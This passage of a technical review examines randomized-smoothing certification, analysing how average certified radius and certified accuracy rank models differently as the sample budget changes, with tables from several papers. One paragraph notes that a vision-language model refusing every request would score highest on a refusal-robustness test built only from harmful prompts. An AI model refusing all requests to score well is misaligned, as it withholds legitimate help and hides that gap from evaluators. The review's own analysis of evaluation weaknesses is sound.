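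The problem is more realistic when one class dominates. If 90 per cent of the test inputs belonged to one class, a constant classifier would have an ACR of 3.4σ at 100,000 samples, which few real models could match. Switching to certified accuracy would not help much, because the constant classifier is correct and certified on every majority-class input and so would score 90 per cent at every radius up to the ceiling. This weakens one of the reasons *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* gives for choosing that metric, which is that a classifier that favours the majority class cannot score well unless it is also correct and certified. Averaging the radii within each class and then across classes would bring the constant classifier's ACR back to 1/K of the ceiling.

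Safety tests can have the same weakness. Seferis and colleagues certify whether a vision-language model, which answers text prompts about images, still refuses a harmful request after someone alters the image. Their test prompts are all harmful, so a model that refused every request would get the highest possible ACR, about 1.6 with their σ of 0.5 and 10,000 samples. An evaluator would have to include harmless requests to detect such a model.

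### Why confident inputs count for so much

The theorem is an extreme case of an effect present in every model's ACR. In the earlier comparison, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 corrects only 9 noisy copies in every 1,000, yet it adds as much to ACR as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76, which corrects 760. Sun and colleagues also point out that the radius changes by more than 1,000σ per unit of p_A when p_A is close enough to 1 (above roughly 0.9997). Below one half the radius does not change, so a training method that raised the correct class's probability from 0.1 to 0.49 on a thousand difficult images would leave ACR unchanged.

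ACR favours confident inputs more strongly when the budget is larger. With 100 samples, raising the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only about 0.12σ to the certified radius on average, because most of the gain lies above the largest radius that 100 samples can certify. Raising it from 0 to 0.76 adds about 0.28σ. With 100,000 samples, each increase adds about 0.7σ. Drawing more samples therefore makes the measurement more precise and also shifts the weights within the score towards inputs on which a model is already nearly certain. This suggests that when a larger budget reverses a ranking, it should usually favour the model that is very confident about some inputs over the one that is moderately confident about many.

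Sun and colleagues tested whether a training method could exploit this preference. They started from Gaussian training and made three changes:

- After a warm-up period, they discarded training images whose p_A was still low.
- They sampled images with large certified radii more often.
- For each noisy copy that the network got right, they searched for noise of the same length that would make it fail, so that training could still improve images with p_A near 1.

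On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, ACR rose from 0.562 to 0.760. Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 rose from 9.4 to 29.0 per cent, while the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 68.7 to 59.3 per cent. CAT-RS, the best earlier method in the comparison, had an ACR of 0.757. On ImageNet, a simplified version recovered 85 to 97 per cent of previous methods' ACR gains over Gaussian training, depending on the noise level.

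The result is good evidence that a method can match years of progress in ACR while concentrating on easy images. The claim to a new record is weaker at the two lower noise levels. At σ = 0.25, the new method averaged 0.561 over three training runs (standard deviation 0.002), against a single figure of 0.562 for CAT-RS. At σ = 0.5, it averaged 0.759 and was barely ahead. The lead is clearly larger than the variation between runs only at σ = 1, where the new method averaged 0.843 against 0.815.

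It is also unclear whether ignoring hard images causes the harm. When Sun and colleagues discarded hard images at σ = 0.5 without making the other change, ordinary accuracy was 68.4 per cent, almost the same as for Gaussian training in the main comparison, and certified accuracy was higher at every radius above zero that they report. At σ = 1, discarding images lowered ordinary accuracy from 51.5 to 46.8 per cent. The search for harmful noise, used alone, lowered it at all three noise levels. Some of the loss may therefore come from emphasising large radii in training, whichever images the method keeps.

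### The case for ACR

When certified accuracy curves cross, ACR still ranks the models without anyone having to choose a radius. But it does so as if an attack were equally likely to have any length up to the ceiling, and someone who expects only small perturbations has little reason to accept that weighting. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system with a high ACR that never learns to recognise some difficult faces.

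A second argument is that ACR takes accuracy into account. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) notes that a higher noise level lengthens some radii but also causes more mistakes, each of which counts as zero, so raising σ does not automatically raise ACR. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, for example, the ACR of Gaussian training rose from 0.486 at σ = 0.25 to 0.562 at σ = 0.5, then fell to 0.534 at σ = 1. But noise never changes the constant classifier's answers, so doubling σ doubles its ACR.

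Some gains in ACR also reflect real improvement. In the experiment above, the share of images certified at radius 1.5 more than tripled, which is useful to anyone who needs protection at that distance. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, but they object that the average hides the accuracy lost at small radii. *MACER*, which trains for large radii directly, has to limit the same effect during training, because the steep slope of Φ⁻¹ near 1 would otherwise make the training updates explode. Its loss function therefore stops rewarding an input once the estimated radius reaches 4σ. This is just above the ceiling at the standard budget, so the limit steadies training without removing much of the incentive to produce large radii.

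For comparisons at a fixed budget, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels. They recommend the p_A curve for comparisons that should hold across budgets.

### What has happened since

There seems to be no published rebuttal of the paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Three of its researchers, Sun, Mao and Vechev, have since followed their own advice and compared models by certified accuracy at each radius in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). They reuse the σ = 1 model from the earlier paper when they need a specialist model for large radii. They had trained it to show how easily a method can raise ACR, and it turned out to be strong at those radii.

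Others still treat ACR as a headline result. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes it as indicating "the overall robustness across the entire test set". The paper reports a state-of-the-art ACR of 2.886 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with σ = 1 and 10,000 samples. With that budget no digit can get a radius above 3.20, and the paper's MNIST models classify about 95 or 96 per cent of digits correctly, so the highest ACR they could have obtained was about 3.1. A better model could have scored only slightly higher. With 100,000 samples the maximum radius would have been 3.81, and the same model would probably have scored higher.

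## When does the order by certified accuracy depend on the budget?

The order of two models by certified accuracy depends on the budget when their p_A curves cross. A p_A curve shows, for each probability p, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with probability at least p under noise.

The constant classifier and the 0.9 classifier are an extreme case. The constant classifier's curve is flat at 50 per cent up to p = 1, while the other stays at 100 per cent up to p = 0.9 and then drops to zero, so they cross at 0.9. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, certifying a radius of 1 takes at least 95 votes out of 100, or 877 out of 1,000. An input with p_A = 0.9 reaches the first threshold about 6 per cent of the time and the second about 99 per cent of the time. At this radius, the constant classifier's certified accuracy is therefore 50 per cent with either number of samples, while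 the 0.9 classifier's rises from about 6 per cent with 100 samples to about 99 per cent with 1,000, which reverses their order.

### The vote share that a radius requires

Each extra vote raises the lower confidence bound, so for any r, σ, N and α there is a smallest number of votes, k*, that lifts it to the threshold q = Φ(r/σ). Dividing by N gives the required vote share, t = k*/N. For large N,

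t ≈ q + z_α√(q(1 − q)/N).

The second term is a safety margin, which shrinks as the budget grows. For r = σ and α = 0.001, q is 0.841, and the required share is 0.95 with 100 samples, 0.877 with 1,000, 0.853 with 10,000 and 0.845 with 100,000.

An input's vote share is usually close to its p_A, so certified accuracy at radius r is roughly the height of the p_A curve at t. A smaller budget raises t, and the model can no longer certify at r the inputs whose p_A lies between the old and new values of t.

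Seferis and colleagues used this argument in 2024 to bound how much a small budget can reduce certified accuracy. If the values of p_A are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the loss compared with an unlimited budget is at most about z_α/√N. They used z_α = 3.29, which gives a bound of 33 percentage points at 100 samples. The measured losses were smaller on average. Seferis and colleagues later found that a vision-language model's certified accuracy, averaged over radii, was about 15 per cent lower with 80 to 100 samples than with 10,000.

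They also point out that no general formula can give the loss at a particular radius, because the loss depends on the model and the dataset. Two models can therefore lose different amounts at the same radius. A model loses more if many of its inputs have a p_A just above the share that the larger budget requires.

### Converting a result from one budget to another

An evaluator who has the p_A curve can calculate the certified accuracy for a different budget without rerunning the model. Cohen and colleagues did a version of this in 2019 by projecting how one ImageNet model's certified accuracy would change with N if the vote shares stayed the same.

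Sun and colleagues set out the procedure in an appendix. Their example is a model trained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, which somebody wants to certify cheaply on a small device with N = 100 and α = 0.01. For a radius of 0.5 the steps are:

1. Compute q = Φ(0.5), which is 0.691.
2. Find the smallest vote share whose lower confidence bound reaches q. With 100 samples this is 0.81.
3. Read the height of the p_A curve at 0.81. For their own model it is 31.6 per cent, which is the expected certified accuracy.

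The same model scored 36.5 per cent at this radius with the standard 100,000 samples and α = 0.001. A stricter α also raises the required share, which would be 0.84 with 100 samples and α = 0.001.

The conversion also works in the other direction, so published certified accuracies can give the p_A curve. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, a vote share of 0.81 gives a lower bound of 0.806 and a radius of 0.864 at σ = 1. The published certified accuracy at radius 0.864 is therefore the height of the p_A curve at 0.81. Sun and colleagues report certified accuracies of 33.9 per cent at radius 0.75 and 31.1 per cent at radius 1.0 for their model. Linear interpolation gives 32.6 per cent at 0.864, one point above the 31.6 in their worked example. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely on converted differences of less than a point, though it does not affect the method.

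The same conversion gives uneven losses across the models in Sun and colleagues' example. At radius 0.5 and the standard budget, Gaussian training and their model both scored 36.5 per cent. At the smaller budget, Gaussian training drops to about 27 per cent, roughly five points behind their model, which gets 32 or 33. Consistency, which trains the network to give similar answers on different noisy copies of an image, scored highest of the four models at the standard budget, with 37.8 per cent, and CAT-RS scored 37.2. At the smaller budget, Consistency gets about 32 per cent and CAT-RS about 33, so those two and Sun and colleagues' model are too close to rank.

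Converting from a small budget to a large one is much less reliable, because inputs can all get a unanimous vote from 100 samples even if 100,000 samples would give them very different radii. Sun and colleagues assume that the measured vote shares equal the true probabilities. They recommend a large N for measuring the curve and leave corrections for small N to future work.

### When one curve is higher everywhere

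Suppose two models use the same noise level, and model A's p_A curve is at least as high as model B's at every probability. Then A's expected certified accuracy is provably at least as high as B's at every radius, for any budget and failure probability they share.

1. An input's chance of being certified at radius r is the chance that its correct class receives at least k* votes. This chance never falls when the class's probability p rises. To see why, imagine deciding each vote by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting a vote if the number is below p. If p rises and the random numbers stay the same, some votes may be added but none can disappear.
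2. Sort each model's test inputs by p, from highest to lowest. Since A's curve is at least as high everywhere, A's tenth-highest p is at least as high as B's tenth-highest, and the same holds at every other rank. The images at a given rank may differ between the models.
3. At every rank, A's input therefore has at least as good a chance of being certified as B's. The average of these chances is the expected certified accuracy, so A's is at least as high as B's.

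The same proof applies to the average certified radius (ACR), because an extra vote never shortens a radius. If changing only the budget reverses the ACR order of two models, as it does for the constant classifier and the 0.9 classifier, their p_A curves must cross.

Sun and colleagues state this condition without proof, and only for probabilities from 0.5 to 1. Leaving out probabilities below 0.5 makes almost no difference, because an input whose p is below q has at most an α chance of being certified. When α = 0.001, the part of the curve below q can therefore change the expected score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

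The proof also assumes that CERTIFY's first sample identifies the right class. For inputs with p just above one half, whether it does depends partly on the runner-up class, which the p_A curve does not show. The effect should be small except at radii close to zero.

### When the curves cross

Suppose A's curve is higher than B's below some probability p× and lower above it. A leads at radius r if the required vote share is below p×, and B leads if it is above. The order at r therefore reverses between two budgets when p× lies between the shares required at the two budgets. If the curves cross twice between those shares, the order is the same at both budgets.

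Gaussian training and SmoothAdv are such a case in published results for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which first shifts each training image in the direction that most harms the smoothed classifier and then trains on noisy copies of the shifted image.

Sun and colleagues report these certified accuracies with 100,000 samples:

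| Radius | Gaussian training (%) | SmoothAdv (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3 | 73.4 |
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 0.75 | 32.4 | 47.5 |

In the published scores, which use the standard budget, Gaussian training leads SmoothAdv by 1.1 points at radius 0.25. With only 100 samples, certifying that radius requires 95 votes. The same vote share would certify a radius of about 0.41 at the standard budget, so the scores at radius 0.25 with 100 samples should be close to the published scores at radius 0.41, where SmoothAdv leads.

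The next table gives the expected scores at radius 0.25 for four budgets. Only the last row is published. The other rows are estimates by linear interpolation between the published scores at radii 0.25 and 0.5.

| Sample budget (N) | Votes required | Radius with the same vote share at N = 100,000 | Gaussian training (%) | SmoothAdv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.41 | 56 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 877 | 0.29 | 64.3 | 64.4 |
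| 10,000 | 8,526 | 0.26 | 66.2 | 65.3 |
| 100,000 | about 84,490 | 0.25 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

Gaussian training and SmoothAdv have the same certified accuracy at about 1,000 samples. Cutting the number of samples from 100,000 to 100 lowers certified accuracy by about 10 points for Gaussian training and about 5 for SmoothAdv, because Gaussian training has roughly twice as many inputs with p_A between 0.845 and 0.95.

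The p_A curves cross at about 0.875 whatever the budget, but the certified accuracy curves cross at a radius of about 0.28 with 100,000 samples and 0.16 with 100. Below 0.16 Gaussian training leads with either budget, and above 0.28 SmoothAdv does. Between these two radii, Gaussian training leads with 100,000 samples and SmoothAdv leads with 100.

Some leads are too large for a change of budget to overturn. At radius 0.5, SmoothAdv scores 57 per cent at the standard budget and Gaussian training scores 50. With 1,000 samples, SmoothAdv would still score about 54 per cent, while Gaussian training would score no more than 50, because a smaller budget would not raise its score. An evaluator can make this check with the leading model's curve and a single score for its rival.

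#### The choice of baseline

The crossing point also depends on how carefully the weaker method was trained. Sun and colleagues trained their Gaussian model on four noisy copies of each image, to match the usual setting for newer methods. The older Gaussian model that Cohen and colleagues published had a certified accuracy of 77 per cent at radius 0, 61 per cent at 0.25 and 42 per cent at 0.5. SmoothAdv's curve crosses that model's at a radius of about 0.11. At 0.25, SmoothAdv leads by more than four points with 100,000 samples, and reducing the budget would only widen its lead, so a paper that used the older baseline would show no reversal there.

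### Which published models have a stable order

Sun and colleagues compared the p_A curves of seven training methods on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels. Besides Gaussian training, SmoothAdv, Consistency, MACER, CAT-RS and their own method, they included SmoothMix, which adjusts how confident the smoothed classifier is. They name seven pairs in which one curve is higher everywhere, and two more follow from these:

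| Noise level (σ) | Higher curve | Lower curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Sun and colleagues' method | CAT-RS, Consistency, SmoothAdv |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | Consistency, SmoothAdv |
| 0.5 | CAT-RS | SmoothMix |
| 1.0 | Sun and colleagues' method | MACER |
| 1.0 | CAT-RS | SmoothMix, MACER |

The seven methods form 21 pairs at each of the three noise levels, or 63 in all. In the other 54 pairs, each method has the higher published certified accuracy at one or more radii, so the two curves cross. The curve for Gaussian training crosses every other method's curve at all three noise levels. It is the highest from p_A = 0.5 to about 0.65, but not after that.

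A method can have the best average certified radius without having the highest curve. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues' method has the best average certified radius, but its curve is the lowest of the seven for every p_A below 0.75.

Many of these crossings would matter little in practice. At σ = 1, for example, SmoothAdv scores 0.1 to 1.3 points higher than SmoothMix at every radius up to 1.75, but 0.2 points lower at radius 2.0. Retraining the models could erase differences this small.

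The same is true of some strict orderings. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.75, Sun and colleagues' main model scores 48.3 per cent and CAT-RS scores 48.2. Over three training runs, however, their method averaged 48.15 per cent, slightly below CAT-RS. The strict order therefore applies to these particular trained models and might not hold for the methods in general.

### Why training for large radii makes curves cross

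Certifying a large radius requires a p_A close to 1. Methods that aim at large radii therefore raise the p_A curve near p = 1, and they usually lower it near p = 0.5. Sun and colleagues found that the newer methods leave more inputs with a p_A near 1, and also more with a p_A near 0, than Gaussian training does.

Changing one setting of a single method can have this effect. SmoothAdv limits how far it shifts each training image. When Salman and colleagues raised this limit in steps from 0.25 to 2.0, certified accuracy fell at small radii and rose at large ones. They took the best result at each radius across noise levels and other settings, so the pattern does not depend on one badly chosen model.

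Sun and colleagues saw the same trade-off at a fixed noise level of 0.5. Their method searches for harmful noise in steps, and taking more steps makes the attack stronger. Increasing the number of steps from 2 to 10 reduced certified accuracy at radius 0 from 66.2 to 54.1 per cent, but raised it at radius 1.75 from 14.5 to 24.6 per cent. The two versions have the same certified accuracy at a radius of about 0.88.

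One likely reason is that a network has limited capacity, and these methods use more of it on images that the network already classifies well. To test this, Sun and colleagues measured the average size of the gradient, which determines how training changes the network's parameters, for easier images (p_A above one half) and harder ones (p_A below one half). Under Gaussian training, the gradient for the easier images was 0.45 times as large as for the harder ones. The ratio was 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS. They measured finished models, so the ratios show how strongly each method still weights easy images relative to hard ones after training. They do not prove that the extra weight on easy images caused the worse performance on hard ones.

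The trade-off is not inevitable, and some changes raise or lower the whole curve:

- At σ = 0.25, Sun and colleagues tried sampling images with large certified radii more often and changed nothing else. Accuracy at radius 0 stayed at 81.3 per cent, the same as for Gaussian training, and certified accuracy rose by between 2.7 and 3.9 points at the other three radii.
- On ImageNet at σ = 1, CAT-RS ties with Gaussian training at radius 0, with 43.6 per cent, and beats it at every other radius in their table.
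- An attack can also be too strong. When Sun and colleagues made the steps of their search four or eight times as large as in their chosen setting, certified accuracy fell at every radius.

In each of these comparisons, the published scores suggest that the order would be the same at any budget, although the tables list only a few radii and the accuracy curves could cross slightly between them.

### How precisely the crossing can be located

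Reading the p_A curve at a single point ignores the randomness of the votes. When certification requires 95 votes from 100 samples, an input is certified about 6 per cent of the time if its p_A is 0.90, 62 per cent if it is 0.95, and 92 per cent if it is 0.97.

The exact expected score is a weighted average of the curve's height around the required share. The weights follow a beta distribution with parameters k* and N − k* + 1, the same family that gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 95 votes out of 100, the mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.023. For the standard budget at the same radius, the standard deviation is about 0.001.

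With 100 samples per image, this averaging raises the estimate for Gaussian training from 56 to about 57 per cent and the estimate for SmoothAdv from 60 to about 61, so SmoothAdv still leads. Near a budget where the order switches, the two averages are almost equal, so a single run could show either order. With 100 samples per image, the noise draws alone would make Gaussian training's score vary by about 0.14 points from run to run on 10,000 test images, and by about 0.6 points on 500.

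Variation between training runs matters more for locating the crossing. In Sun and colleagues' three runs of their own method at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 had a standard deviation of 0.34 points. They do not report one for Gaussian training or SmoothAdv. If Gaussian training's lead at that radius were 0.5 points instead of 1.1, the methods would be level at about 3,300 samples instead of about 1,000. The order would still reverse between 100 and 100,000 samples, but the budget at which it reverses is only a rough estimate.

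All of these comparisons also require both models to use the same noise level. A p_A of 0.95 gives a radius of 0.41 at σ = 0.25 and 0.82 at σ = 0.5, so the model with the higher p_A curve may have smaller certified radii if its noise level is lower.

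## Do measured rankings change with the budget?

Rankings can change with the budget, though the clearest measured case involves two models with nearly equal scores. Seferis and colleagues measured the average certified radius (ACR) of seven models published by Cohen and colleagues, each at seven sample budgets. One pair changed places, and neither model ever led the other by more than about 7 per cent.

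Each model has its own noise level, which Cohen and colleagues used for training as well as certification. Four of the models classify CIFAR-10 images and three classify ImageNet images. Seferis and colleagues tested them on every 20th CIFAR-10 image and every 100th ImageNet image, which gives 500 images from each dataset, with α = 0.001. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Sample budget (N) | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
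|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| 50 | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.206 | 0.202 |
| 100 | 0.121 | 0.203 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| 250 | 0.154 | 0.258 | 0.354 | 0.371 |
| 500 | 0.174 | 0.292 | 0.395 | 0.410 |
| 1,000 | 0.192 | 0.319 | 0.430 | 0.448 |
| 10,000 | 0.238 | 0.385 | 0.501 | 0.513 |

The model with σ = 0.5 has the highest ACR at 25 and 50 samples, but the model with σ = 1 has the highest from 100 samples onwards. Seferis and colleagues do not comment on this reversal, since their aim was to find out how much a small budget reduces the certified radius.

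For the same share of votes, σ = 1 gives twice the radius of σ = 0.5. The σ = 0.5 model therefore leads only if its ACR, measured in multiples of its own σ, is more than twice the other model's. This ratio is 2.14 at 25 samples, 2.04 at 50, 1.91 at 250 and 1.95 at 10,000, so the σ = 0.5 model leads at the two smaller budgets and the σ = 1 model leads at the two larger ones. The ratio probably starts high because CERTIFY abstains at 25 samples unless at least 21 votes agree, and fewer images reach that share under heavier noise. Its slight rise after 250 samples suggests that the σ = 0.5 model has more images with p_A close to 1, whose radii keep growing as the maximum certifiable radius rises. The σ = 1 model's lead falls from a peak of 4.8 per cent at 250 samples to 2.4 per cent at 10,000.

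With only 500 images, these gaps are too small to support a general conclusion about the two noise levels. At 10,000 samples the σ = 1 model leads by 0.012, about what two images with the largest possible radius would add to its ACR. At 25 samples, where the largest possible radius is smaller, the σ = 0.5 model leads by 0.008, about what six such images would add to the σ = 1 model's ACR.

The order of these two noise levels also depends on which trained models an evaluator compares. For Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples, Sun and colleagues report an ACR of 0.562 in their main comparison and 0.525 in the table that tests the parts of their method. The accuracies differ too, so the two rows probably describe different trained models. Both tables give 0.534 at σ = 1, so the σ = 0.5 model ranks higher in the main comparison and lower in the other table, with no change of budget.

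### The ImageNet results

On ImageNet the order of the three models is the same at every budget:

| Sample budget (N) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.095 | 0.148 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.155 | 0.241 | 0.313 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 0.326 | 0.425 |
| 250 | 0.266 | 0.414 | 0.537 |
| 500 | 0.301 | 0.471 | 0.603 |
| 1,000 | 0.333 | 0.602 | 0.663 |
| Labelled 10,000 | 0.477 | 0.734 | 0.875 |

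The last row is labelled 10,000 samples but almost certainly shows results for 100,000. Sun and colleagues report 0.476, 0.733 and 0.875 for Gaussian training on ImageNet with 100,000 samples, and Seferis and colleagues describe the ImageNet experiment as going "from 100000 to 100". The size of the increase in ACR also rules out the printed label. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples raises the radius ceiling by 0.74σ, or 0.18 at σ = 0.25. The smoothed classifier gets about 67 per cent of the images right at that noise level, so its ACR could rise by at most about 0.12, but in the table it rises by 0.144.

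The value of 0.602 for σ = 0.5 at 1,000 samples also looks wrong. It is 28 per cent higher than the value at 500 samples, while the other two models gain 10 or 11 per cent. A similar gain would put the true figure at about 0.52, which would leave the order unchanged.

The order is stable, but the margins change with the number of samples. The σ = 1 model leads the σ = 0.5 model by 30 per cent at 100 samples and by 19 per cent in the last row. The same proportional change would have reversed a lead of less than 9 per cent at 100 samples.

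### Other measurements at more than one budget

Some papers vary the budget for a single system, which shows how quickly its score falls with fewer samples but not whether two systems would rank differently. Seferis and colleagues (2025) certified LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model, at budgets of up to 10,000 samples. Its ACR with 100 samples was about 60 per cent of its value at 1,000 and about half of its value at 10,000. The corresponding figures for the CIFAR-10 models above are similar, at 63 or 64 per cent and 51 to 55 per cent.

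Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, certified four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft (Azure), Google, Amazon and Clarifai. Their method cleans each noisy copy of an image with a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, before sending it to the service. Because every query costs money, they used only 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. They used these results to compare two kinds of denoiser. When they repeated the Azure test with 1,000 copies per image, certified accuracy rose, but they repeated it with only one kind of denoiser, so they did not test whether a larger budget would change the comparison.

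*Dual Randomized Smoothing* comes closer to testing rankings. In that paper, Sun and colleagues train a network to pick the best noise level for each image from a short list. They make the training labels by estimating the image's certified radius at each noise level and comparing the results. The finished systems had almost the same certified accuracy whether they used 100, 1,000 or 10,000 samples for these estimates.

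Using 100 samples may still put the noise levels in the wrong order for some images. The labels give similar weight to noise levels with similar radii, so confusing two such levels does little harm. Errors on individual images can also average out over a large training set.

Many comparisons use a single sample budget and find only a narrow margin between methods. In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) certify classifiers against changes such as brightness, contrast and blur, using 1,000 samples per image and 500 ImageNet images. For brightness, their method certifies 69 per cent of images and two earlier methods certify 68 and 67 per cent, so each method is five images ahead of the next.

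### Does every model shrink by the same factor?

Two models can change places only if a change of budget multiplies their scores by different factors. In their 2024 paper, Seferis and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this factor:

ACR with N samples ≈ (1 − Θz_α/√N) × ACR with unlimited samples.

The constant Θ depends on how p_A is distributed over the test set. It is 1.64 if p_A is at least 0.8 for every input, and 2 if the values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Seferis and colleagues suggest that realistic distributions fall between these cases.

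The derivation for the first case has four steps:

1. Use the normal approximation to the lower confidence bound given earlier.
2. Replace Φ⁻¹(p) with 5.063[p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135], an approximation for p above one half that Haim Shore published in 1982.
3. Keep only the part of the loss that is proportional to 1/√N. An input then keeps a share 1 − 0.135h(p_A)z_α/√N of its radius, where h(p) = [p^−0.365(1 − p)^0.5 + p^0.5(1 − p)^−0.365] / [p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135].
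4. Treat h as a constant, 12.14, for all p_A of at least 0.8. Since 0.135 × 12.14 is 1.64, every input loses the same share of its radius, and so does the average.

For the evenly spread case, Seferis and colleagues integrate over all values of p_A and get an ACR of σ(0.796 − 1.603z_α/√N). Dividing 1.603 by 0.796 gives Θ ≈ 2. Integrating numerically with the exact Φ⁻¹ gives almost the same answer, so Shore's approximation introduces little error here.

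Step 4 is the weak point because h follows the U-shaped relative loss described earlier and grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. A model with many inputs near p_A = 1 should therefore have a larger Θ than the formula allows.

The CIFAR-10 measurements support this. The next table shows each model's ACR at smaller budgets as a share of its ACR at 10,000 samples. The last column gives the Θ that makes the formula fit each model's scores at 1,000 and 10,000 samples.

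| Noise level (σ) | Kept at N = 100 | Kept at N = 1,000 | Fitted Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 51% | 81% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 53% | 83% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 86% | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 55% | 87% | 1.8 |
| Formula with Θ from 1.64 to 2 | 41–52% | 86–88% | – |

The share of the radius kept at 1,000 samples rises steadily with σ, although Seferis and colleagues conclude that the loss is independent of the noise level. A classifier makes fewer mistakes under light noise, so more of its inputs have a p_A near 1, where a small budget reduces the radius most. Seferis and colleagues also conclude that the results support their formula well, and it does work as a rough guide to the size of the loss.

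The formula fits the ImageNet models less well. If the last row of the ImageNet table is for 100,000 samples, the fitted Θ is 3.3 at σ = 0.25 and 2.7 at σ = 1.

### How large a lead is safe?

The formula gives a rough test of whether a lead could disappear with more samples. In the worst case, the leading model has the smallest plausible Θ and its rival has the largest, so the rival gains more from a bigger budget. With Θ between 1.64 and 2, the leader stays ahead at every larger budget if its relative lead is more than

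(1 − 1.64z_α/√N) / (1 − 2z_α/√N) − 1.

At 1,000 samples, z_α/√N is 0.098, so the expression equals 0.840/0.805 − 1, or 4.4 per cent. The table also gives the result for Θ between 1.8 and 2.7, the range fitted to the four CIFAR-10 models.

| Sample budget (N) | Safe lead if Θ is 1.64 to 2 | Safe lead if Θ is 1.8 to 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | – |
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
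| 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The second column has no entry for 100 samples because the formula is inaccurate at that sample size. With Θ = 2.7, it predicts that a model keeps only 17 per cent of its radius, far less than any of the four models kept. Their measured losses of radius at 100 samples also differ much less from one another than the formula predicts. Among these four, going from 100 to 10,000 samples could overturn a lead of at most 9 per cent.

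These thresholds assume that two models' p_A distributions differ no more than the chosen range of Θ implies, so they can fail for newer training methods, which can differ more. Based on published certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, cutting the budget from 100,000 to 10,000 samples reduces ACR by an estimated 6 per cent for Gaussian training, 8 per cent for SmoothAdv, 10 per cent for CAT-RS and 11 per cent for Sun and colleagues' method. The formula predicts about 4 per cent for all four. The newer methods lose more because they push more inputs towards p_A = 1.

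### Are published leads large enough?

Sun and colleagues compare seven methods on CIFAR-10, all measured with 100,000 samples. Ranking the methods by ACR at each noise level gives 18 pairs of neighbours. The lead is less than 0.6 per cent in seven pairs, below the wider threshold of 0.9 per cent, and at least 2.5 per cent in the other 11. With 10,000 samples the corresponding threshold is 3 per cent, and ten of the 18 leads would have been at or below it. Scores on ImageNet can be just as close. At σ = 1, SmoothAdv, SmoothMix and Sun and colleagues' method all score between 1.040 and 1.047.

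Sun and colleagues' claim to the best ACR at the lower noise levels rests on two of the seven narrow leads. Their method scores 0.564 against CAT-RS's 0.562 at σ = 0.25, and 0.760 against 0.757 at σ = 0.5, a lead of about 0.4 per cent each time.

A change of budget affects these two leads differently. At σ = 0.25, the p_A curve of Sun and colleagues' model is higher than that of CAT-RS everywhere, so no budget should reverse the expected order of these two trained models. A lead below the threshold can therefore still hold at every budget, and the p_A curves, when available, show whether it does.

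At σ = 0.5 the curves cross. CAT-RS certifies more images at small radii and Sun and colleagues' model certifies more at large ones. Converting the published accuracies to smaller budgets gives these estimates:

| Sample budget (N) | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.554 | 0.549 |
| 10,000 | 0.678 | 0.677 |
| 100,000 (published) | 0.757 | 0.760 |

The two methods would be almost level at 10,000 samples, and CAT-RS would lead at 1,000. These estimates interpolate linearly between the published radii, so the 0.001 difference at 10,000 samples means little. The difference at 1,000 is more reliable because the ceiling at that budget removes most of the extra radius that puts Sun and colleagues' method ahead.

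MACER and Consistency show the same pattern at σ = 1. MACER leads 0.760 to 0.757 at the standard budget, but with 1,000 samples Consistency would lead roughly 0.605 to 0.598. In both pairs, the model with more inputs near p_A = 1 ranks higher at the larger budget, as expected from the toy classifiers.

#### Variation between training runs

Leads this small may also disappear if the models are retrained. Over Sun and colleagues' three training runs, the standard deviation of their method's ACR was 0.0022 at σ = 0.25 and 0.0011 at σ = 0.5. If CAT-RS varies by the same amount, the difference between one run of each method has a standard deviation of about 0.003 at σ = 0.25 and 0.0016 at σ = 0.5. The published lead at σ = 0.25 is less than one standard deviation. At σ = 0.5, their method's average ACR over the three runs is 0.0017 above that of CAT-RS, or about one standard deviation.

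Three runs give only a crude estimate of the spread, and the CAT-RS figures come from a single model. Still, a larger budget would not resolve these comparisons, because it would measure each trained model more precisely without showing how another training run would turn out. The lead at σ = 1 is much larger than the variation between runs and well above both thresholds for 100,000 samples.

#### How often a claim rests on ACR

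Such margins matter because seven of the ten state-of-the-art claims in Sun and colleagues' survey rely on ACR alone. The other three papers report higher certified accuracy at every radius. If the models use the same noise level, this is much better evidence that their ranking will hold at other budgets.

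## Is the same number of samples a fair budget for every model?

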